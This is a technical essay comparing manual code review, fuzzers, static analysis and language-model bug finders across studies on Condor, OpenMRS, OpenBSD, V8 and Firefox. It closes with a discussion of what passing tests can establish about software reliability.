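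He regards security as the best argument for finding bugs anyway. A bug that nobody has run into can still be dangerous, because ordinary users encounter inputs more or less by accident, while attackers choose theirs. If a crash requires one particular 32-bit number, a random input will almost never contain it, but an attacker who knows the number can send it every time. An ordinary video never has 65,536 slices in one frame, but an attacker can make one that does.

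This argument applies only if an attacker can supply the input and gain something from the failure. Schloegel and colleagues found that maintainers tend to ignore memory leaks in programs such as assemblers, which run briefly and don't take input from attackers. A miscompilation in GCC usually causes harm only if a programmer happens to write code that triggers it. A similar mistake in a browser's JIT compiler is much more dangerous, because any website can send the browser code written to trigger it.

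## Measured comparisons of people, fuzzers and static analysis

To compare people with tools fairly, researchers would give both the same program, use the same rules to count the bugs each found, and record how long each took. Few researchers have come close to this. In most comparisons, the people and the tools also tended to look for different kinds of flaw, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results is due to the method.

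### Reading compared with testing by hand

The best-controlled experiment, one of the oldest, involved no automated bug-finding. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 students from the University of Maryland. They used four small programs containing 34 bugs, some made by the original programmers and others planted.

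Each participant examined three programs, using a different method for each. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the program's specification without seeing the code. In structural testing, they read the code and chose inputs that would together run every statement. Only then did they receive the specification to compare with the outputs. In code reading, they worked out what each small part of the program did without running it, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.

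The professionals found 1.24 more bugs per program by reading than by testing, averaged over the two kinds of testing (the 95% confidence interval is 0.73 to 1.75). They also found 1.11 more by functional than by structural testing. Together, these two estimates give reading's lead over each kind of testing:

Reading − functional = 1.24 − 1.11/2 ≈ 0.7 bugs per program

Reading − structural = 1.24 + 1.11/2 ≈ 1.8 bugs per program

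The professionals also found bugs faster by reading, although most of their experience was with functional testing and the code had no comments. NASA's *A comparison of software verification techniques*, which appears to describe the same experiment, concludes that reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost.

The students' results were less clear. In the first group, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing. In the second, smaller group, the three methods did not differ significantly. Reading was best for interface bugs, where one part of a program relies on a wrong assumption about another. Functional testing was best for control bugs, where the program takes the wrong branch.

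These programs were short enough to read in one session, and the testers wrote their inputs by hand and judged the outputs themselves. The experiment is good evidence that careful reading can beat a small number of well-chosen tests, but much weaker evidence about fuzzing. A fuzzer can run more inputs in a second than these testers could write in a day, but it usually checks the outputs much more crudely than a person with a specification would.

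### An audit of Condor and two commercial tools

Barton Miller, who started the first fuzzing project, later helped compare manual auditing with static analysis on Condor, a large system that distributes computing jobs across networks of computers. Kupsch and Miller's *Manual vs. Automated Vulnerability Assessment* describes an audit from 2005 and 2006 that began with diagrams of Condor's components, the trust between them and the resources worth attacking. The auditors used these diagrams to decide what code to read, because reading all of it line by line was not feasible.

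They collected 15 serious vulnerabilities, a couple of which came from outsiders, and wrote code to exploit each one. Kupsch and Miller then ran Fortify and Coverity, two commercial static analysis tools that security practitioners had recommended, on the same version of Condor. Fortify found six of the 15, and Coverity found one of those six.

Seven of the 15 were coding mistakes and eight were design flaws. Neither tool found any of the design flaws. Fortify found six of the coding mistakes and missed one, which was in code that the test machine didn't compile. All six involved functions well known for causing security problems, such as those that pass text to the operating system as a command. Kupsch and Miller think a simple text search could have found them.

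One of the design flaws was in how Condor checked a user's identity. The check worked only if no one but a file's owner or the administrator could create a file with a particular name and owner. But on UNIX, any user can create a hard link, a second name for an existing file that keeps the original owner. To detect this flaw, a tool would have to understand why Condor was checking the file.

Fortify reported 15,466 defects and Coverity 2,686. Kupsch and Miller checked a sample, concentrating on the defects most likely to affect security, and found no significant vulnerability that the audit had missed. This design favours the auditors, because their own findings made up most of the list used to score the tools, and thousands of the tools' reports went unread. Kupsch and Miller don't say how many hours the audit took. The tools date from about 2008, and newer ones may do better, at least at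 finding coding mistakes.

The Condor auditors were specialists using a method they had developed, so they probably did better than most readers would. In another experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how willing they were to report a suspicion.

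### Four methods on a medical records system

The largest comparison, *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), applied four methods to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. In two of them, people attacked the running application. In systematic testing, they worked through 131 test cases based on a security standard, and in exploratory testing, 62 students tried whatever they thought might work.

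The other two methods each used two automated tools. One method used static analysis tools, and the other used dynamic tools, which generate requests and send them to the running application without access to its source code, much like a black-box fuzzer.

| Method | Vulnerabilities found | More severe ones | Found by no other method | Average found per hour by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
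| Exploratory testing by people | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic testing by people | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |

The four methods found 1,033 different vulnerabilities, but more than one method found only 30 of them. The two manual methods together found 198 and the two automated ones found 845, with 10 counted in both totals.

The researchers classed 329 of the 1,033 vulnerabilities as more severe. The tools found at most 159 of these (142 + 17), so at least 170 came only from people. But this result depends heavily on how the researchers classified and counted vulnerabilities. Of the students' 165 more severe findings, 100 were cases of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's code in another user's browser. The students found all 100 within a short time. If the researchers had counted them as one problem,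 exploratory testing would have had 66 severe findings, fewer than half as many as static analysis.

They also downgraded 233 of the static analysis findings, which concerned functions that accept web requests without enough restrictions. The static analysis tools had rated these as high severity or above, while one of the dynamic tools rated a similar problem as low. The downgrade seems reasonable, but it put static analysis behind exploratory testing in the number of severe vulnerabilities found. With the original ratings, static analysis would have had 375, more than twice as many as exploratory testing.

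Counting rules matter even more for the dynamic tools, which raised 787 correct alerts about only 23 different vulnerabilities. In an earlier study of a smaller medical records system, Austin and colleagues credited a dynamic tool with finding 710 vulnerabilities, while six people found eight in a combined 30 hours of exploratory testing. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier team counted each alert as a vulnerability. If so, most of the tool's 89-to-1 lead could come from duplicates.

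The hourly rates in the table come from students on a security course. At those rates, the students took about 27 minutes to find each vulnerability with exploratory testing and about 51 minutes with static analysis. When the researchers ran the static analysis, they found an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour, or one every two to three minutes. The difference between students and researchers using static analysis was much larger than the difference between any two of the students' methods.

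Both manual methods involved testing a running application, so these results do not measure code reading. The students did, however, understand what a medical records system is for, while the dynamic tools worked without that knowledge.

### Fuzzers compared with static analysis

In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) tested 13 fuzzers and five static analysis tools on 112 known vulnerabilities. They knew of no earlier systematic comparison of the two. The vulnerabilities were in seven C and C++ programs from Magma, a benchmark that puts old bugs back into recent code. Each fuzzer had ten 48-hour runs on each program.

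At first, the two approaches seemed about equally good. The fuzzers together found 43 of the vulnerabilities and the static analysis tools found 40, with only 10 in common. Hassler and colleagues describe the two sets as nearly disjoint. But if the two approaches had found their bugs independently of each other, they would still have had only about 15 in common:

43 × 40 / 112 ≈ 15

The overlap is therefore small mostly because each approach missed more than 60% of the bugs, and it is only weak evidence that they are suited to finding different ones.

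The count of 40 was also too high. It was automated, and it included any bug for which a static analysis tool reported a similar type of problem anywhere in the same function. Two researchers read all 424 reports in the relevant functions and checked whether each described the known bug well enough for a reviewer to identify it. Only 35 did, and these covered 12 of the 112 bugs. The count for CodeQL, the best static analysis tool, dropped from 31 bugs to eight. The count for AFL++, the best fuzzer, stayed at 37 because Magma directly records whether an input has triggered a bug.

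After this correction, between 57 and 69 of the 112 bugs were missed by every tool. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* had earlier reported that individual static analysis tools missed between 47% and 80% of 192 vulnerabilities. It used a similar kind of automatic matching, so the true figures are probably higher.

The fuzzers could not trigger some bugs on the systems where they ran. One bug in PHP requires a 32-bit number to overflow, which happens only on 32-bit systems, and the team had compiled everything for 64-bit processors. A static analysis tool can in principle consider both kinds of system, though this tends to produce more false alarms.

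Hassler and colleagues estimate that AFL++ used 58.5 cents of electricity for each bug it found and CodeQL used 0.4 cents. Even if CodeQL is credited with only eight bugs, it used less than two cents per bug. These estimates leave out people's time, which costs far more. The static analysis tools produced about 44,000 reports, and checking 424 of them took each researcher about 20 hours. At that rate, one person would need more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to check them all. People also have to investigate a fuzzer's crashes and write its harnesses, although Magma provides the harnesses ready-made.

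All 112 bugs are also of a kind that a fuzzer can detect if it triggers them. The researchers left out security flaws unrelated to memory safety, such as information leaks, so the comparison can't be extended to logic bugs.

### How hackers should divide their time

Teams looking for vulnerabilities usually combine these methods. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020), Nosco, Marrero and colleagues asked whether such a team should study a few programs closely or quickly set up fuzzers for many. They divided 12 people from US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, into two teams of six with similar levels of experience.

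The target was a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. In the depth-first strategy, a team spent four days on two programs that accept network connections by default. In the breadth-first strategy, the team could choose from about 1,000 other packages and was told to give up quickly on any that were hard to fuzz. Each team tried both strategies, in opposite orders. The researchers then ran every harness three times for 24 hours.

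| Team and strategy | Harnesses | Bugs found in each of three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Team B, breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |

Breadth-first teams found about 11 times as many bugs. They wrote about five times as many harnesses, and each harness found about twice as many bugs. The bugs they found were also generally more serious, and only they found any that let a program write outside its memory. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined both teams' results, but neither team's results alone met the researchers' strict threshold.

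Nosco and colleagues concede that a thousand packages contain more bugs than two programs, and that the two programs were harder than average to analyse. They reply that this is the reason to search broadly. Their argument works for someone who wants to find as many bugs as possible in a whole system, but not for someone who has to secure one particular program.

The experiment also can't show how reading compares with fuzzing. The bug counts come from running the harnesses, so a flaw that someone noticed in the code counted only if a fuzzer also triggered it. Many participants were beginners, and four days is very little time to study unfamiliar software closely. Jurczyk, for example, spent 20 months on the Windows registry.

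### What people who found serious flaws had used

Another approach is to ask how people found important vulnerabilities. Zalewski, AFL's author, listed high-impact flaws in widely used software and sent an anonymous survey to the people who had reported them. According to SecurityWeek's *Many High-Impact Flaws Discovered Using Fuzzers*, about 80% had replied when he published his first results. Fuzzers were "omnipresent" in the answers, and AFL was the most common. Respondents had not relied on static analysis or on tools that combine symbolic execution with ordinary runs.

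The survey included a question about whether each discovery came from manual analysis, automation or luck, but SecurityWeek gives no percentages. "Omnipresent" could mean that fuzzers found most of the flaws, or that nearly everyone had used one, perhaps to learn the code. The survey also covers only successful searches, so it doesn't measure how often people ran a fuzzer or read a program for weeks and found nothing. As Zalewski acknowledged, some flaws never become public because a company's own security team finds them first.

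### Does automation find far more?

Continuous fuzzing has found tens of thousands of bugs, far more than any group of human auditors has published. But no one has audited the thousand projects being fuzzed by hand, so these totals mainly reflect how cheaply developers can keep a fuzzer running on a lot of software. When people and tools have worked on the same program, sometimes the people have done better and sometimes the tools have.

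| Study | Target | Found by people | Found by tools | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupsch and Miller | Condor | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Elder and colleagues | OpenMRS | 198 | 845 | 10 |
| Jurczyk | Windows registry | More than 50 | 1 | Not reported |
| Hassler and colleagues | 112 known bugs in C and C++ programs | No people took part | 43 by fuzzers, 12 by static analysis | Does not apply |

The tools had a large lead only on OpenMRS. That lead came from static analysis and consisted mostly of less severe findings. The tools that resembled fuzzers found only 23 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS.

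The evidence on severity slightly favours people. All eight design flaws in Condor were serious, and neither tool found any of them. On OpenMRS, people's lead in severe vulnerabilities depended on how the researchers treated two large groups of similar findings. Tools can find serious flaws too, as Fortify did in Condor and the breadth-first teams' fuzzers did in OpenWrt.

The time spent per bug varies too much to give a general figure. Nosco's breadth-first teams spent less than one person-day per bug, and the depth-first teams spent between six and nine. Jurczyk spent roughly nine working days per vulnerability that Microsoft fixed, assuming he worked on the audit full time. His rate is similar to the depth-first teams', but he was an expert reporting confirmed vulnerabilities in heavily studied code, while the teams' figures count crashes that software had sorted into distinct bugs.

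The most consistent result is that each method finds flaws the others miss. Even the dynamic tools, which found the fewest vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, found 13 that no other method did. The exception is Condor, where the tools found nothing significant that the auditors hadn't, though most of the tools' reports went unchecked. A team that used only the method with the highest total would therefore usually miss some flaws that other methods could find.

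None of these researchers gave expert auditors and a well-built, coverage-guided fuzzer the same code and the same amount of time. Jurczyk came closest, but his fuzzer was basic. The Condor auditors were looking for broken trust between components, and the students testing OpenMRS mostly found ways to inject code into web pages, whereas fuzzers with sanitizers look mainly for memory errors. There is good evidence that automation finds far more memory errors than people do across large amounts of software, where a crash or sanitizer report is enough to confirm a bug. The little direct evidence on design flaws and missing permission checks suggests that people find more of them.

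## Language models that read code compared with fuzzers

In 2026 Google ran a nearly direct comparison of reading and fuzzing on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a language model reading the code instead of human auditors. Such comparisons are now practical because a model can read every change to a large program the day a developer makes it.

### From a source file to a confirmed bug

Carlini and colleagues describe the procedure they used with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the FFmpeg flaw:

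1. Set up the program and its source code on a system with no internet connection.
2. Ask the model to rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Start a separate copy of the model on each file, beginning with the highest ranks, and ask it in one paragraph to find a vulnerability.
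4. Let the model read the code, form a hypothesis and run the program to test it, as many times as it needs to.
5. Accept one of two answers: that there is no bug, or a report with an input that reproduces one.
6. Give each report to another copy of the model, which checks that the bug is real and not a minor problem that hardly any user would meet.

Testing each suspected bug made it practical to find flaws with language models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes earlier experiments in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. Mozilla's newer system, which its engineers built on their existing fuzzing infrastructure, writes and runs a test for each suspected bug.

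The model has replaced the part of a fuzzer that chooses inputs, but a separate oracle still usually determines whether a test has succeeded. For memory errors, that oracle is AddressSanitizer. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, every one was real, largely because the sanitizer had filtered out wrong guesses before anyone saw them.

Google's system, Big Sleep, starts from a recent change to the code instead of a file. Project Zero (2024), Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, describes its first real discovery, in the database SQLite. SQLite gives each column in a query's condition a number, and uses −1 for a row's built-in ID. One function subtracted 1 from this number and used the result as a position in an array. This short query made it write to position −2, before the start of the array:

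```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The harness that OSS-Fuzz used for SQLite didn't include the `generate_series` feature, so it could not have found the bug. Project Zero then ran AFL on a version that did include it, starting from files that contained both of the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours, and it seemed able to do so quickly only if a starting file was very close to the query above. As the team conceded, AFL is a poor choice for SQL because the parser rejects most of its inputs. In 2024 the team still thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as Big Sleep.

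### Two harmless mistakes in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. In 1998 its developers added selective acknowledgement to their version of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. TCP numbers the data it sends, and selective acknowledgement lets the receiver list which ranges have arrived, so the sender resends only what is missing. The sender keeps a list of the missing ranges, called holes. If it has sent bytes 1–20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1–10 and 15–20, the list has one hole, 11–14.

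When another acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD shrinks or deletes any holes the acknowledgement covers. It also adds a hole to the end of the list if the acknowledgement reveals a later gap. Mythos Preview found two mistakes in this code.

OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was within the data it was currently sending, but didn't check the start. The missing check is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.

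The other mistake was in how OpenBSD handled an acknowledgement that deletes the only hole and also adds a new one. OpenBSD would try to attach the new hole to the one it had just deleted, write through a null pointer and crash. This looked impossible because, in the example, the acknowledged range would have to start at or before 11 to delete the hole and after 20 to add another.

One number can meet both conditions because of how OpenBSD compares positions. TCP's numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero, so OpenBSD treats *a* as earlier than *b* if *a* − *b* is negative when read as a signed 32-bit number. This works as long as the two are less than 2³¹ apart, which real positions always are. But since nothing checks the start of the range, an attacker can choose any value. Suppose they choose 2³¹ + 18, or 2,147,483,666:

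start − 11 = 2,147,483,655, which wraps around to −2,147,483,641

20 − start = −2,147,483,646

Both results are negative, so OpenBSD treats the start as before 11 and also after 20. It deletes the hole, tries to add another and crashes. An attacker could use this to crash any OpenBSD computer that responded over TCP.

A reader who noticed only the missing check or only the null pointer would probably have dismissed it. To find the flaw, someone has to consider the two together and ask whether the comparison can go wrong. A fuzzer could produce the number above without this reasoning, by flipping the highest bit of an ordinary value such as 18. But it would also need an open connection with exactly one hole in the list, and someone would probably have to write a harness specifically to produce that.

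The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. It also produced several dozen other findings, so each cost a few hundred dollars on average. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### Six months on V8

Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, the JavaScript fuzzer he had helped design. Both look for bugs in newly added V8 code. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test program for each bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, Google's system for sorting crashes, which files the reports. These are the totals from April to September 2026:

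| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities with a fix, without known duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Which system looks better depends on the row. Big Sleep filed the most reports, but many concerned V8's configuration, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that didn't work properly. These faults are real but have little effect on security. Fuzzilli is far ahead if only vulnerabilities are counted, but many of its reports were duplicates or needed no action.

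ClusterFuzz filed one of these on 11 May and closed it later that day because the test program no longer crashed V8. Most likely a developer had just fixed the same bug in response to another report. ClusterFuzz had failed to match the two reports because their stack traces differed slightly. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities with at least one fix that referred to the report. About 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports met this criterion, compared with 47% of Big Sleep's.

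Groß calls the result roughly a tie, and a difference of eight could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to beat a fuzzer on V8, because Fuzzilli is designed specifically for JavaScript engines. Groß doesn't compare the cost per bug. Engineers had put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient, but not Big Sleep.

According to the bug tracker, the two systems overlapped on 25% of the vulnerabilities. If this is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities they found, the systems had about 16 of 66 in common. Groß also used experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate the overlap in what the two systems could find in principle, which was roughly 60%.

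The tracker tends to underestimate the overlap, probably in part because of how it handles duplicates. If both systems find a bug but ClusterFuzz fails to match the reports, developers attach their fix to one report and the other isn't counted. Timing probably contributes too, since Fuzzilli may report a bug within hours, and Big Sleep can't find it if a developer fixes it before Big Sleep's next daily run. An experiment on old bugs avoids this timing problem, but it could overestimate the overlap because the model's training data may include descriptions of some of the bugs.

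Even with the higher figure, a large share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two systems. Fuzzilli generates JavaScript programs and watches for failures, so it could hardly have found the faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. It probably has the advantage when several ordinary-looking statements happen to trigger rare cases in different parts of the engine, because no single part of the code would give a reader a reason to try that combination. Groß recommends using both methods.

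Language models and fuzzers can also exchange inputs while they run. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Gondar, which combines language-model agents with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java. The agents add inputs to the fuzzer's collection, and the fuzzer gives the agents promising inputs to reason about. If an agent's input nearly triggers a flaw, the fuzzer may mutate it into one that does.

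### Firefox in April 2026

Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Mozilla gives exact numbers for two groups and says the remaining 111 divide roughly into thirds:

| How the bug was found | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 | 9% |
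| Other models in the same system | About 37 | 9% |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | About 37 | 9% |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 | 10% |

Mozilla's models therefore found about four-fifths of the bugs, and fuzzing found at most a tenth. But Mozilla had been fuzzing Firefox for years and had already fixed most of what its fuzzers could find, while the models were going through much of the code for the first time. Fuzzing and similar techniques still led to about 37 fixes, which was, if anything, more than all methods together had produced in a typical month of 2025. Most of the bugs the models found were old, so they may find fewer once Mozilla has worked through these.

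Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It gives the high rating to any bug with certain symptoms, such as a use-after-free that AddressSanitizer reports, without checking whether an attack would work.

Some of these bugs show what the fuzzers had missed. One required an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number. Another was 20 years old and involved a function that looks up entries in a table. The function could call itself, and the inner call could reorganise the table and free the old memory while the outer call was still using it.

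A third bug would not have crashed anything by itself. Firefox runs web pages in restricted processes and gives its main process more power over the computer. An attacker who had taken over a restricted process could have sent the main process a wallpaper image to decode, and any flaw in the decoder would then have put the main process at risk. A reviewer would recognize the problem only by knowing which process should trust which data. Mozilla considers this kind of reasoning hard to automate, and says bugs that cross between processes are notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing.

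When Mozilla announced the 271 fixes, it said that an elite human researcher could have found all of the bugs. It had also seen no category of vulnerability that people could find and the model couldn't. The first claim is easier to make in hindsight, since some of these bugs had been in a heavily studied browser for 15 or 20 years. But it suggests that the model was finding the same kinds of flaw as an expert reader, only faster. Fixing the bugs still required people, more than 100 of whom contributed code.

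### Backlogs in other well-tested software

Results were similar outside Firefox. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, all of which had already been fuzzed. Anthropic's previous models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe of five categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595.

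They also reported thousands of other vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical in severity. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. By April 2026, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so outsiders could check very few of them.

Developers with access to the models have since described similar results. At Microsoft, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the collaboration software SharePoint in April, according to a ProPublica article that Techdirt republished. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using Gemini models to find, sort and fix vulnerabilities in Chrome. Google says its system found a 13-year-old vulnerability and helped fix more than 1,000 security bugs in two updates (Mehrotra, 2026, *Google's AI is digging up Chrome bugs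 that humans missed for years*).

The most telling account, *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), comes from a much smaller project, radare2, a tool of over a million lines for analysing compiled programs. The code had been through years of fuzzing and static analysis, and its maintainer, pancake, had fixed everything found by a security service from OpenAI. Anthropic's scanner then produced 372 reports, each with steps to reproduce the problem and a sanitizer log. The maintainer could test every report and saw no false positives.

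### Comprehension or another kind of search

Finding the OpenBSD bug seems to require comprehension, in the sense of predicting a flaw before running the code. But a model may not explain a bug clearly until after the crash. In the SQLite case, where Project Zero could follow each step, the agent started with only a vague hypothesis about "incorrect constraint handling" and wrote a query to test it. The query crashed because of a slightly different bug, and the agent explained exactly what was wrong only after that. Project Zero found this a little like the work of human researchers, who also often start with one idea and find something else. The agent didn't predict the flaw, though, and it used a model from 2024.

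Anthropic's test on 21 old logic bugs provides better evidence of prediction. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run and was credited with finding a bug if any of them produced different results in the faulty and corrected versions. The model had only the faulty version and received no score until the run was over. These bugs don't normally cause crashes, so running the program was little help unless the model could work out the correct result.

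Without knowing which rule the program broke, the model found 11 of the bugs by reading the code and none by fuzzing. The 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution in the runs where the model had the rule also came mostly from reading the code. The model found them while reviewing the source, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had reasoned correctly about the broken rule. Some successes may have been luck, but a thousand guesses is far fewer than a fuzzer makes in a minute.

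A proof is another sign of comprehension because it must account for every input the theorem covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The need for so many runs suggests that the model didn't fully understand OpenBSD's networking code, since a model that did should find the flaw every time it read the relevant file. Some of the thousand runs covered other files, so the total doesn't show how often the model missed the flaw. But models do vary from one run to the next. In the talk *An age of experimentation*, Dullien (2026), a security researcher at OpenAI, says that models can read code and write a coherent account of how it works, but warns that they add randomness to any process that uses them.

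Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports on a test by the security vendor Echo of how much different models agree. Echo gave three widely used open-source projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with the same instructions and validation process. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model each, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

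Echo concludes that different models notice different weaknesses. Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose the projects contained 288 issues and each model found a random sixth of them, regardless of what the others found. The expected numbers would be:

Found by one model: 3 × 288 × 1/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 100

Found by two models: 3 × 288 × 1/6 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 20

Found by all three: 288 × 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 ≈ 1.3

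This is a crude estimate of the total, because the models did not do equally well and some issues must be easier to find than others. But it means the models don't necessarily have different specialities. Each may just miss most of the issues, in which case running one model three times might find nearly as many as running three different models once each.

Small overlaps don't rule out comprehension, since people who understand code also miss flaws. None of the 30 developers who reviewed a small web application found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. A reader can understand every line of a function and still not consider what happens when a number wraps around.

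The models' failures at repair are harder to dismiss. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. Both had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The three researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and chose complicated cases. People make this mistake too, as GPSD's maintainers did when they fixed an overflow in only one place. Still, a model that fully understood why a program failed should do better.

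These systems are probably best described as searching through hypotheses, guided by some comprehension of the code. Each fuzzer attempt tests a single input, while a hypothesis such as "this counter can hold larger numbers than the table" covers a whole class of inputs, so a thousand hypotheses can cover far more than a thousand fuzzer attempts. Judging how much the model understands requires knowing how many of its hypotheses are right, but published results rarely include that number because the sanitizer filters out the wrong ones. Echo's study gives a partial figure for severity ratings, which are also predictions. It sent 55 findings rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 as high.

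## What a program's passing its tests can establish

Developers test programs both to find bugs and to decide whether a program is good enough to use. For that decision, they need to know what it means when the tests find nothing. Regehr ran a million random programs through CompCert without finding a miscompilation, but a result like this doesn't rule out bugs. AFL ran on SQLite for 150 CPU-hours without finding a bug that was there.

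### Dijkstra's remark and its exceptions

The best-known comment on this comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that testing can reveal that a program has bugs but can never establish that it has none. He offered this as a corollary of an argument about a circuit in his university's computer. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so it had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds, trying them all would take:

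1.8 × 10¹⁶ × 0.00002 seconds = 3.6 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 11,400 years

The circuit would perform only a tiny share of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of convincingly showing such a device to be correct is to take its internal structure into account rather than treat it as a black box.

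He thought large programs made this worse. If each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability roughly *p*ᴺ. A program made of a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has only about a 37% chance of being correct.

The remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs is too strong if taken literally, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a programmer's newsletter, points out. If a function has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. This shows that the function has no bugs, as long as the tester can recognise a wrong answer and the result depends only on the input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. According to a comment in *float test.cc*, a test of code that converts such numbers to text and back, trying every one took 12 minutes on a single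 thread. But the method quickly becomes impractical for larger inputs. At the same speed, testing a function of two 32-bit numbers would take about 98,000 years.

Testers can also combine tests with reasoning. Suppose a function decides whether a year is a leap year, and someone establishes by reading the code that it uses only the remainder after dividing the year by 400. If the function passes tests on 400 consecutive years, it is correct for every year. The tests alone could not establish this, because the function might contain a special case for the year 9999.

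### The bound from *n* passing tests

For most programs, testers can only take a sample. Suppose a program fails on a proportion *p* of the inputs it receives in real use, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently from that use. The program passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is reasonably compatible with *n* passes, set this equal to 5%:

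(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the program fails on at most 0.3% of inputs. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

"95% confident" here means that if the failure rate were any higher, the program would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance the program is this reliable, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

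The formula doesn't depend on the program's length or the number of possible inputs, so it works equally well for a pocket calculator, a web browser or the rare behaviour of an AI model. But the bound never reaches zero, so a service that passed a million tests and then handled a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. If hours of operation take the place of tests, the same formula gives:

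3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours ≈ 340,000 years

The program would have to run for that long without failing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued against using testing to confirm such figures. They considered a slightly stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

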